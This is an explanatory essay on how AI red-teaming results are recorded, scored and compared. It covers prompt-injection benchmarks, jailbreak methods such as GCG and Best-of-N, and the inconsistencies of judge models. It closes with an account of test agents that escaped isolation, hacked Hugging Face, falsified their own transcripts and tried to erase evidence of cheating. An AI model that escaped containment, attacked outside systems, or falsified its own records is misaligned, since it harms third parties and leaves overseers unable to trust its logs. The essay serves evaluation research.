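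Unless the record lists the assistant's tools, a reader can't tell whether a reply reports a real action or an invented one. Suppose a tester asks the bakery's assistant about a stranger's wedding cake, and it replies, "I've cancelled that order." The assistant cancelled a real couple's order if it had access to the order system, and made the cancellation up if it didn't.

Even a tool call in the transcript can be ambiguous, because the same harmful call may appear whether or not a setting pushed the agent to make it. Many model providers have a setting that pushes a model to call a tool it might not otherwise have called. *AgentHarm* (2024) reports that this can work as a jailbreak by itself. For example, the software may fill in the start of a tool call, which suggests to the model that it has not refused the request.

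Earlier conversations can also change what a transcript means, even when the transcript itself is complete. Suppose the assistant opens a chat by offering to deliver to 14 Mill Lane. It has remembered the address if the tester provided it yesterday, but if the tester has never heard of Mill Lane, the assistant has disclosed another customer's address.

### What the system could work out for itself

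A system may also receive information that nobody meant to give it, such as the folder path in AgentHarm's error messages. AgentHarm, a benchmark released in October 2024, has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Dubois and colleagues credit the discovery of the leak to a 2025 analysis by Meng and colleagues.

Two agents might use the same words to decline to write a fraudulent email, one because the email is fraudulent and the other because it has read the word "benchmark" and behaves well in tests. The first refusal is good evidence of how the agent will treat a real fraudster, while the second is very weak evidence. A model that recognises a test might also become more willing to help, on the grounds that nobody will get hurt, so the leak could have moved the scores in either direction.

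A fair measurement of the folder path's effect requires running the tasks again with the path hidden. Comparing runs that contained an error message with runs that didn't would be unfair, because an agent that refuses immediately never calls a tool and so never triggers a tool error. The runs without errors would contain more refusals even if the path had no effect.

Dubois and colleagues record this kind of context for their own hacking challenges in a five-row table covering the task, the model's settings, the agent's scaffold, the environment and what the agents knew. According to the last row, the agents knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks but had not been explicitly told that it was an evaluation. That is worth recording, although AgentHarm is a reminder that an agent may find out anyway. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) and its Korean counterpart jointly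 tested three agents in scenarios meant to mirror real deployments, and found behaviour in the transcripts that suggested the agents were aware of the simulation.

### What the tester was trying to do

Suppose none of the bakery's 200 transcripts contains a customer's address. This is some evidence that the assistant protects addresses if the team instructed testers to try to get them. It is hardly evidence at all if the instructions mentioned only the secret flavour, because then nobody was trying to get an address.

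The tester's level of access determines who else could carry out the attack. In one transcript, the tester mentions "Project Marmalade", the bakery's internal name for the launch, and the assistant responds as if they were a colleague and reveals the flavour. If the tester found the name on the bakery's Instagram page, any customer could do the same. If they got it from the system prompt, the attack may work only for insiders.

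Limited access also weakens a finding that testers found no flaws. At Generative Red Team 2, most of the reports that the judges accepted came through a simple chat interface. McGregor and colleagues point out that many documented attacks use software to search through far more prompts, or use the model's internal parameters. Participants' failure to break a model through the chat interface would be weak evidence that it could withstand an attacker with those methods.

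Whether a behaviour is a fault depends on what the developer intended. When the bakery's assistant gives a persistent customer 20% off, it is working well if the owner built it to haggle. Otherwise, it is giving away her money. McGregor and colleagues argue that nobody can show a violation of a system's intended use unless the developer has stated what that use is. In the legal-advice finding at their event, participants received a model card that could be read as supporting legal advice, but did not receive another document that ruled it out. Someone reading the model card would conclude that OLMo was bad at a supported task, while someone reading the other document would conclude that it was doing something it should not have been doing.

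### An experiment on instructions

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how testers' instructions affect the results. Michael Feffer also led the 2024 review of six exercises, with a different team. For the new paper, he and his colleagues first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that used human testers and 190 that automated the attacks. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, how precisely they named a harm, and the rules testers had to follow. Some were one sentence long and others exceeded five hundred words. Some publications printed the instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some didn't describe them.

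The team then experimented by varying the instructions while keeping the attacker and its method the same. It started with five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI had used with human testers. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of precision. For physical harm, the least precise version named only the general category, the next named loss of life, and the most precise added one specific way of causing it.

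This produced 45 versions. The same model then acted as the tester and wrote 100 attacks from each version, and an automatic procedure refined them against five openly available models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A single judge model scored all of them.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Examples of attacks or topics | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
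| Definition of the harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Precision in naming the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Some changes were larger than these averages show. For physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, moving from the general category to loss of life cut the success rate from 13.9% to 5.1%. Feffer and colleagues attribute this drop to safeguards that are strong against severe, explicitly named harms but that vaguer attacks can evade. For psychological harm, the most precise instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7% across all five targets. A team that wrote precise instructions would therefore rate these two risks further apart than a team that wrote general ones.

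Attacks based on different organisations' instructions also gave the model different roles to play, even when the target and category of harm were the same. Some first drafts strayed far from their brief. The drafts meant to test for loss of autonomy included a request to explain climate change and another for a coffee-shop logo. A reader who saw only those two requests couldn't tell what the attacker was after, and might count the harmless replies as evidence that the model was safe.

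The evidence is strongest for the kind of harm and the level of precision, because the researchers varied these deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the original instructions, and there were only five originals, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% could be due to some other difference between them. Length was the strongest predictor in the main analysis but had no significant effect when the researchers analysed a proprietary frontier model separately as the target. No people took part, and human testers might follow their instructions less closely or ask the organiser to clarify them.

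Feffer and colleagues also found that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the system it tests. This conclusion depends heavily on which systems are compared. When they added the better-defended frontier model, their estimate of the variation between targets rose so much that the factor for changing the target would be about 5.7.

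They also write that a success rate can't be interpreted without the exercise's instructions. This seems too strong for a rough estimate, since none of the properties in the table changed the overall rate by more than 7.3 percentage points. But a change of that size could easily reverse a close ranking of two systems. Their argument is most convincing for claims that something does not happen, because an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody was instructed to look for.

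### Context in red-team datasets

A red team that takes its attacks from a published dataset depends on whatever context the dataset's makers recorded. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, of whom twelve had created their own red-teaming datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

People who reused a dataset often adopted its definition of harm too. One said he had inherited his definition of toxicity from an earlier paper, through a classifier based on it. Another disagreed with how HarmBench, a widely used collection, labelled prompts about copyright, and removed 100 of them. When prompts pass from one dataset to the next, a reader may have to check several papers to find out why they were considered harmful and which ones were removed.

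The interviews also suggest that some of the context never existed. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only with single messages, not longer conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants tended to assess risk for people in general, without deciding who would use the system or where. There were exceptions, including a participant who first asked what the application was for, because testing an insurance company's assistant requires different data from testing other assistants.

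Some of the participants' difficulties show why this matters. One researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country was different. Another team, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A reader in Lagos or Seoul would want to know about that selection before treating a good score as evidence about local users. The judges at Generative Red Team 2 had similar trouble with material that is taboo in one culture and celebrated in another, and with answers that were harmful only if the user had bad intentions.

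Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic datasets than about companies testing their own products. A company's red team tests a particular system for a particular group of customers, so it is more likely to think about context, though perhaps less likely to write it down, since everyone on the team already knows it.

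### How much context is enough

One objection to recording context is that there is always more to record, such as the tester's mood or the time of day. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite Lucy Suchman, who argued that nobody can fully specify people's interactions with technology in advance, because those interactions depend on local circumstances. If she is right, no list of context will be complete, and a team that tries to write a complete one will have less time for testing.

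A team can limit its records to details that would change the finding if they were different. If the bakery's output filter had been off instead of on, the team would have to reword its claim about leaks, so the archive should include the filter's setting. The tester's keyboard can be left out because it wouldn't affect the claim. Sampling settings should be recorded because they can change success rates.

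The context a team needs depends on the claim it is making. To show that the assistant gave away the flavour once, the team needs the system prompt and the tester's level of access, but not the instructions. To report that this happens in 3% of attempts, or never, it also needs the instructions.

This rule works only if a team knows in advance what might change its finding. Nobody designing AgentHarm would have thought to list the name of a folder. The organisers of Generative Red Team 2 knew that the filter mattered but were wrong about how it worked, so even a careful description written before the event would probably have repeated their mistake.

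Teams can avoid much of this problem by copying technical context instead of describing it. A saved copy of the configuration would have contained the re-prompting setting even if no one had noticed it. A log of everything the model received, including error messages, lets later readers find clues that the designers missed. It is best to make these copies during the test, because the developer may change the model afterward.

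Software can't record intentions, so someone has to write down the tester's instructions, the access they had and what the developer wanted the system to do. The repository for *APEX-Harm* (2026), a benchmark for agents in shared professional workspaces, has a manifest of model versions, settings, retries, exclusions and failure handling. *APEX-Harm* also says that its assumptions about an attacker's capabilities will be documented when its materials are released.

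Teams will still be unsure whether some details matter. The bakery's team, for example, may not know whether it matters that its testers wrote in English. It can repeat a few dozen attempts in French and see whether the results change much, or it can write "all attempts in English" in the record so that someone else can investigate later.

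## Inconsistent inputs and scoring

An archive can hold every attempt, the full configuration and the testers' instructions, and still be wrong about what the system received. The bakery's harness cut every message to 500 characters but logged the full text. A reader of the archive would think the assistant had resisted long attacks in full, when it had received only the first 500 characters of each.

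Comparisons can go wrong even when both archives are accurate. Suppose the bakery tests its old assistant in English with one judge and its new assistant in French with another. If the new one leaks the secret flavour half as often, the cause could be the assistant, the language or the judge, and the bakery can't tell which from the two success rates.

### Attacks that never arrived

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, by the independent researcher Animesh Shaw, audits a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. This attack hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. For example, an attacker might add a line to a flour supplier's price list telling a bakery's agent to email the customer database to a stranger. The benchmark, which Shaw does not name, was meant to plant such lines where agents would find them during ordinary office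 tasks and count how often the agents obeyed.

Each test scenario had a free-text field describing where the attack text belonged. The harness planted the text only if this field matched one of four hard-coded phrases, and otherwise skipped it without warning. The software that generated the scenarios could use other wordings, so 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached an agent. The agents worked instead with the default content of a shared environment, which included one crude attack text. The published results appeared to cover 43 different attacks but mostly covered this one, repeated dozens of times.

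The scoring was also flawed because it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the agent did with it. Suppose the attacker wants the bakery's agent to look up bank details in the database, and the customer has asked when an order will be ready. An agent that ignores the attacker and looks up the order has still used the database, so it counts as hijacked. Shaw scored the same 258 runs by this rule and by a stricter one that checked what the agent had asked the tool to do. Under the loose rule, 56 runs (21.7%) counted as successful attacks, but only three (1.2%) were successful under the strict rule.

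The benchmark also measured how often a defence blocked legitimate work. All the scenarios shared a few emails and files and one database table, so many tasks referred to files that did not exist. When an agent got a "file not found" error and could not finish, the benchmark counted the task as wrongly blocked by the defence. Agents with no defence also had a high rate of wrongly blocked tasks, which was a sign of this fault. Across 282 harmless runs, correcting it reduced the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

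It also overturned a claim that one model, gemma4:12b, could not use tools. The model made valid tool calls on all ten simple tasks. Another model, qwen2.5-coder:7b, failed all ten, and Shaw describes its security as unmeasurable. An agent that cannot act will not carry out an attacker's instructions either, but that doesn't make it secure.

The benchmark's results showed none of these faults because it had stored only percentages, with no record of which tools an agent had called or what it had answered. Shaw found the faults by comparing the source code with the scenario files. The published significance statistics were also based on counts that someone had worked out from rounded percentages.

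### How 62.8% became 0%

The benchmark had reported that 27 of 43 attacks (62.8%) succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. When Shaw tested the model with a corrected harness, none of the 43 succeeded. The model opened the material containing the attack in 41 cases and completed the legitimate part of the task in 72% of the attack scenarios, so incompetence alone does not explain why the attacks failed.

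Two of the faults explain the old figure of 62.8%, which the audit shows was not a measurement of those 43 attacks. The model had mostly faced the one crude text, and the scoring had counted its ordinary use of the database and email as obeying the attacker. Nobody can say how much each fault contributed, because the original runs left no transcripts. Some of the 27 recorded successes may have been real successes for the crude text. The new figure comes from different and subtler attacks, so it is not a corrected version of the old one.

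As Shaw points out, it doesn't show that the model is safe. By the calculation used earlier for clean attempts, 41 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. All the attacks were also fixed in advance, but a real attacker would adapt to the model.

The scoring faults were much easier to measure than the delivery fault. Shaw's new runs produced full transcripts, and applying the old and new rules to the same transcripts showed the size of each scoring error without further runs. (The 21.7% is therefore what the old rule would have reported for the new runs, not a figure the benchmark published.) Measuring the effect of the missing attack texts required new runs, because rescoring cannot show how an agent would have reacted to text it never read.

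The audit has a single author and covers one benchmark, with five tools and 43 attacks. Shaw calculates that detecting even a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per condition. The audit is good evidence that such faults can produce believable numbers, but it gives little indication of how common they are. Shaw considers checking other benchmarks the most valuable next step, and has released the new harness, which saves a manifest with each run and won't start if it can't place an attack text.

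An earlier audit, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), found related faults in two well-known benchmarks. In one of them, AgentDojo, some attack texts overwrote information that the agent needed. In one task, the attack text replaced the items and amounts on a bill the agent had to pay, so the agent was bound to fail whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Another task counted as complete only if the recipient's inbox contained exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and then a second one failed. Fixing such faults raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

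Bhagwatkar and colleagues' other case was Agent Security Bench, the benchmark that had given a perfect security score to models that received nothing. Its harness lets the agent choose a shortlist of tools for each step and then adds the attacker's tool to it. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 73.6% of the time with this forced addition, but only 9.3% of the time when the agent could choose freely from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues call the higher figure inflated, though it could be a fair measure of how often an agent will use a malicious tool that someone has put in front of it. But a transcript that listed the final shortlist as the agent's own choice would be false.

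### Ordinary causes

Recorded inputs can also be inaccurate because a tester wrote up the chat from memory. The tester may write "asked about the new cake" when the message was a long story about a dying grandmother. This paraphrase keeps the topic but omits the story that made the attempt work.

Translation can make a correct verdict look like a mistake, or the reverse. Suppose a tester chats with the bakery's assistant in French and it answers "coing", the French for quince. The judge's rule looks for the English word, so it records "no leak". If the archive keeps only an English translation, a reader will see "quince" in the reply and be unable to tell why the rule missed it.

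Differences in chat formatting are harder to notice. Before a model receives a conversation, software joins the messages into one long sequence, with markers that show who is speaking. The pattern for doing this is called a chat template, and different software may use different templates for the same model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured how much such details matter in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it.

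| Set-up | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's recommended template, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Meta's template, 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues describe all of these as honest attempts a researcher might make. If an archive recorded only the request, the added string and the model's name, that record would match every row of the table.

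*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a testing toolbox from the same university, lists further causes. Some software cuts long inputs at the wrong place because it uses the wrong maximum input length for the model. Some templates insert the current date, so the same archived prompt produces a different input each day.

*AdversariaLLM* also reports inputs that nobody could have typed. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and GCG works on the tokens directly, so it may find a sequence that no typed message would produce. If the archive stores this attack as text, a reader who pastes it into a chat will send different tokens, and the attack may fail. Across 3,000 GCG runs, the filters in existing tools let through impossible sequences in 94% of runs, though these made up only about 2% of the candidates on average. Fixing this and other token errors raised the attack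 success rate on some models by up to 28%. A printed transcript would not show the difference, so *AdversariaLLM* stores the exact tokens sent to the model at every step.

### What a success rate estimates

Two success rates may not be comparable even when every recorded input is right. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why by treating a success rate as an estimate, based on observed attempts, of the probability that an attack succeeds. Three choices define this probability: the goals attackers pursue, the conditions they work under, and the criteria for success. The conditions include the system's settings, the number of tries, and the attacker's access.

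For the bakery, the goal might be to learn the secret flavour, the conditions might be one chat through the public website, and the criterion might be that the assistant names the flavour before the tester does. If the team changes any of these, it is estimating a different probability, and more attempts would only make that new estimate more precise.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "conceptual coherence" for the requirement that two rates estimate comparable quantities. They liken a breach of it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Both survival rates might be accurate, and no significance test would reveal the problem, but the comparison would not show which drug is better.

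Studies can measure even comparable quantities badly, for instance because the test goals don't match the intended ones. One large study of jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category of political activities that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with those rules. They found that answering one request would clearly have broken the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as help to build a lobbying system, without asking it to do so. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against ranking risks by success rate, since one category may have easier requests than another.

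### When identical inputs are unfair

Giving every system exactly the same inputs is often a good start toward avoiding these problems, but those inputs may suit one system better than another.

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the security company Gray Swan tested the model with 85 recorded agent sessions. It replayed each session to the target model from the point where an attack text could appear, and an attacking model wrote the text. The target therefore started with a history of actions that another model may have taken, which the report warns can cause unexpected behaviour. The attacking model had also trained against Anthropic's Claude models. If its methods work best on Claude, other models will look safer than they are. For both reasons, the report advises caution when comparing models.

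Testing a new version of a model with old attacks doesn't show whether it is harder to attack overall. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but when government testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model, the success rate rose sharply. The first result supports only the claim that the new version resists the old attacks, which is useful to know if people are still using them.

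Teams can instead match the attacker's effort, for example by giving testers the same number of hours to attack each system. The conditions are then the same even though the inputs differ. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise argue that comparing toxic speech in English and French requires one definition of toxicity but different test material, because a literal translation may be harmless in one culture and offensive in the other. The archive must contain evidence that the differences were deliberate and helped answer the same question.

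### One try or fifty

The number of tries is the condition that most easily distorts a comparison. It explains the difference between the bakery's 3% for single tries and its 26% for ten. The gap is wider with 50 tries. If an attack works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, GCG and generation exploitation. The latter changes the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. The comparison reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for generation exploitation, and concluded that the second attack was better. But GCG got one response per request, while generation exploitation got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising.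 Even if each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would contain at least one harmful response 98% of the time.

They then ran their own experiment to test whether the settings mattered. Using the same 100 harmful requests, they collected 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings, and later under two more with even greater randomness. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20%, except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as randomness increased. Most of the settings' apparent effect therefore came from counting the best of many tries.

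This happens because the requests differ from one another. With little randomness, each request tends to work either every time or never, so 49 tries achieve little more than one. With more randomness, some requests that always worked begin to fail, and some that never worked occasionally succeed. The average success rate for a single try hardly changes, but 49 tries are enough to find many of the occasional successes.

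This limits what anyone can do with the 92% calculation. Two assistants, each tested on 100 goals, could both have a success rate of 5% per try. On one, every goal has a 5% chance of success at each try, while on the other, five goals always succeed and 95 never do. With 50 tries per goal, the expected share of goals that succeed at least once is 92% for the first assistant and 5% for the second. Nobody can convert one rate into the other without knowing how the successes were spread over the goals. A reader can calculate both rates if the archive has the result of every try, but cannot calculate one from a published percentage for the other.

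Repeating the attacks in the US government's agent hijacking tests raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. This is a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking AI experiments. If every attack had had a 57% chance of working on each try, two tries would have raised the rate to 82%, so some attacks must have been much more reliable than others.

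Repeating a plain request is also a demanding baseline for new attacks. The large jailbreak study gave each of 17 methods about 50 tries but sent the plain request only once as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same plain requests 50 times, with high randomness, 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged harmful. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. But most of the other methods scored below 60% on this model, and it is doubtful that they did better than repeating the plain request.

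A low success rate over all attempts can make a model seem safer than it is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, but participants succeeded against every model. The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and met a test of concealment, so its rates would be lower than if it had counted the action alone.

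### Different judges

If the judge changes between two tests, the results no longer estimate the same probability, just as when the number of tries changes. Suppose the true success rate is *p*, and the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes. On average, the reported rate will be *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). When successes are rare, most of the error comes from failures counted as successes. If *p* is 1%, and the judge recognises every success but wrongly counts 3% of the failures, the reported rate will be about 4%.

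Using the same judge for both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's errors may depend on how a system writes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It nevertheless reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. To produce these figures, the judge must recognise 76% of the successes on the first system and wrongly count 16% of the failures as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting only that the judge is "80% accurate" would hide this difference.

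In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used the GCG attack to collect 1,040 responses from two Llama models, then scored them all with eight automatic judges that earlier researchers had used. One judge looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers trained to detect harm, and four were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. Depending on the judge, the reported success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

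| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A team would conclude that Llama 3 is safer if it used the HarmBench classifier and less safe if it used the moderation tool, but the human reader found little difference. Wan and colleagues could explain both errors by reading the responses. The classifier had missed many successful requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. The moderation tool had flagged refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. It checks only the response, so it can flag a refusal like "I won't help you build a bomb."

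Even the same verdicts can give different success rates, depending on the cutoff. One of the GPT-4o judges scored responses from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Both cutoffs are in use. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 had given none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what counted as harm.

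The human figures come from a single reader, one of the researchers, whose guidelines also involved choices. For weapons, harmful-looking steps were enough even if they wouldn't work, whereas fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm. Different guidelines would produce different rates, so it makes sense to treat the human column as one more judge's scores. The rule behind those scores is at least stated, which is not true of most of the 76 papers.

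The disagreements can be much larger for other attacks. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared the built-in judges of Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack against a model, with a language model acting as judge. Most of Garak's judges are simple rules. The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six. The choice of judge could move a reported vulnerability score by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

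*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automatic judges did little better than chance when checked against 6,642 human ratings of responses to attacks. However, people rated only responses that another automatic judge had already classed as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the judges would look better on a full set of responses. The result still applies directly to the responses that count towards a success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest once the researchers allowed for the judge's false alarms.

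That attack was Best-of-N, which sends many slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the response most likely to be harmful. Each extra response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the bakery's judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes, independently each time, then 50 tries have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success, even if the assistant never leaks anything. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report attacks with many tries separately and to check the successes from those attacks by hand.

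Tone can also affect a judge's scores. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it. If the bakery's new assistant apologizes more often than the old one, a judge with this bias may score it as safer even if it gives away just as much.

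### The same judge on different days

A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same response, because its output is partly random. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, illustrate this with ten responses. Seven are clearly harmful, and the judge always labels them harmful. The other three are borderline, and the judge labels each one harmful half the time. The reported success rate can then be anything from 70% to 100%. Each extreme has a one-in-eight chance, so a team that scored the same responses twice with the same judge could see the rate change by 30 points.

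In one study, a judge model gave ten verdicts on each attack, and the attack counted as successful only if all ten were "harmful". This rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The rate for an attack called PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the judge's randomness was set to zero, which confirms that the judge had caused it. At the highest randomness setting, the rule lowered success rates much more, and one attack's rate was 32%, compared with 86% at zero.

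Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that rates based on one verdict are inflated, but that depends on what should count as a success. Their rule requires ten harmful verdicts in a row. A response that the judge calls harmful nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of meeting it, so the rule excludes many responses that most readers would probably consider harmful. Their evaluation set was also small, and in comparisons with only ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points. The experiments support the need for two teams to use the same rule and judge settings more convincingly than they support this particular rule.

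A team can often repair inconsistent verdicts, unlike missing inputs, by giving all the responses in both archives to one judge with fixed settings. People can then check a sample from each system to find out whether the judge's errors differ between systems. Both steps require the archives to contain the full responses, not just the verdicts.

Some comparisons are reliable without any repair because the gap is so large. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that alters a model's internal workings to suppress refusals. All eight judges ranked it above GCG on both models, by 58 to 91 percentage points, even though they disagreed about which model was more vulnerable to GCG. The ranking of the main attacks also stayed the same in the experiments on repeated verdicts, although the rates fell. A lead of 60 points will usually remain under a different judge, but many claims of improvement rest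 on leads of three points, which may disappear.

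## Altered, reconstructed and machine-summarised records

Scoring old responses again with a better judge helps only if the archive still holds what the system wrote. Even a complete archive can lack this integrity. The spell-checker deleted nothing from the bakery's archive, but it created a false record of a leak by changing "quinze minutes" to "quince minutes".

A record can also be false from the moment the harness writes it. Suppose the bakery's agent interferes with its own tools, so the log shows a stock database look-up that never happened. Comparing the log with a backup from the same day would reveal nothing wrong, because nobody has changed the log since it was written.

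Both possibilities came up in August 2026, when outside investigators studied OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The test was an evaluation that went wrong, not a red-team exercise, but the investigators, like anyone who checks a red team's findings, had to work out from records what an AI system did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the state of those records in unusual detail.

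### The incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specific software vulnerability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for other ways to get credit. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

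The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day as theirs.

### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and asked for more. They soon had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This method is sensible, but it finds only intruders who left signs the searchers already knew about.

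To estimate how much was missing, the investigators used a second record, a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched again and found six. Both results suggested a large gap, although a sample of 15 makes them very imprecise (the 95% intervals run from 7% to 45% and from 20% to 64%). OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them to a transcript. The search missed some transcripts, so the true share was probably a little higher, and METR puts it at roughly 30%.

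OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, selected by a much simpler search for any agent whose transcript mentioned the message board between 7 and 13 July. Of these, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. This set partly overlapped with the earlier one, and together they gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

The wider set changed some findings and made others more precise. The investigators learned from it that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of an agent's name.

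### Measuring what is missing

With the new transcripts, the investigators repeated the tracing test on another 100 messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. They attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and found no agent for the remaining one. (The breakdown in METR's table adds up to 101, perhaps because a message sent by a background script appears twice.) METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of those agents' activity on the board.

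Both figures are somewhat uncertain because of sampling error. Finding 93 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%, and finding 99 in 100 with about 94.6% to 99.8%. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' working environments were reset, suggested a loss of 3% to 4%, which is consistent with these ranges.

This method works whenever two records of the same events are unlikely to lose the same items. A red team could, for example, check its transcripts against the model provider's billing records. But tracing can only measure activity that appears in the second record. An agent that read the board without posting would leave no message to sample. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and left messages elsewhere on the package server, though OpenAI estimates that the copied board held at least 95% of the messages on that server.

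Most of the transcripts are incomplete. Some stop early, and in others a reset erased the most recent part along with the agent's memory of it. Two of the 100 sampled messages fell into such gaps. Both came from the same agent, whose written reasoning mentions finding messages it did not remember sending.

These losses may depend on what the agents were doing. METR found weak circumstantial evidence that some resets followed agents' experiments with falsifying records. Some agents also tried to trigger resets to erase evidence that they had cheated. The investigators saw no sign that any agent succeeded, but a successful reset would have removed the part of the transcript that showed it. Their best evidence against this is that the agents reported repeated failures on the message board, which resets did not wipe.

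### Reconstructed times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them.

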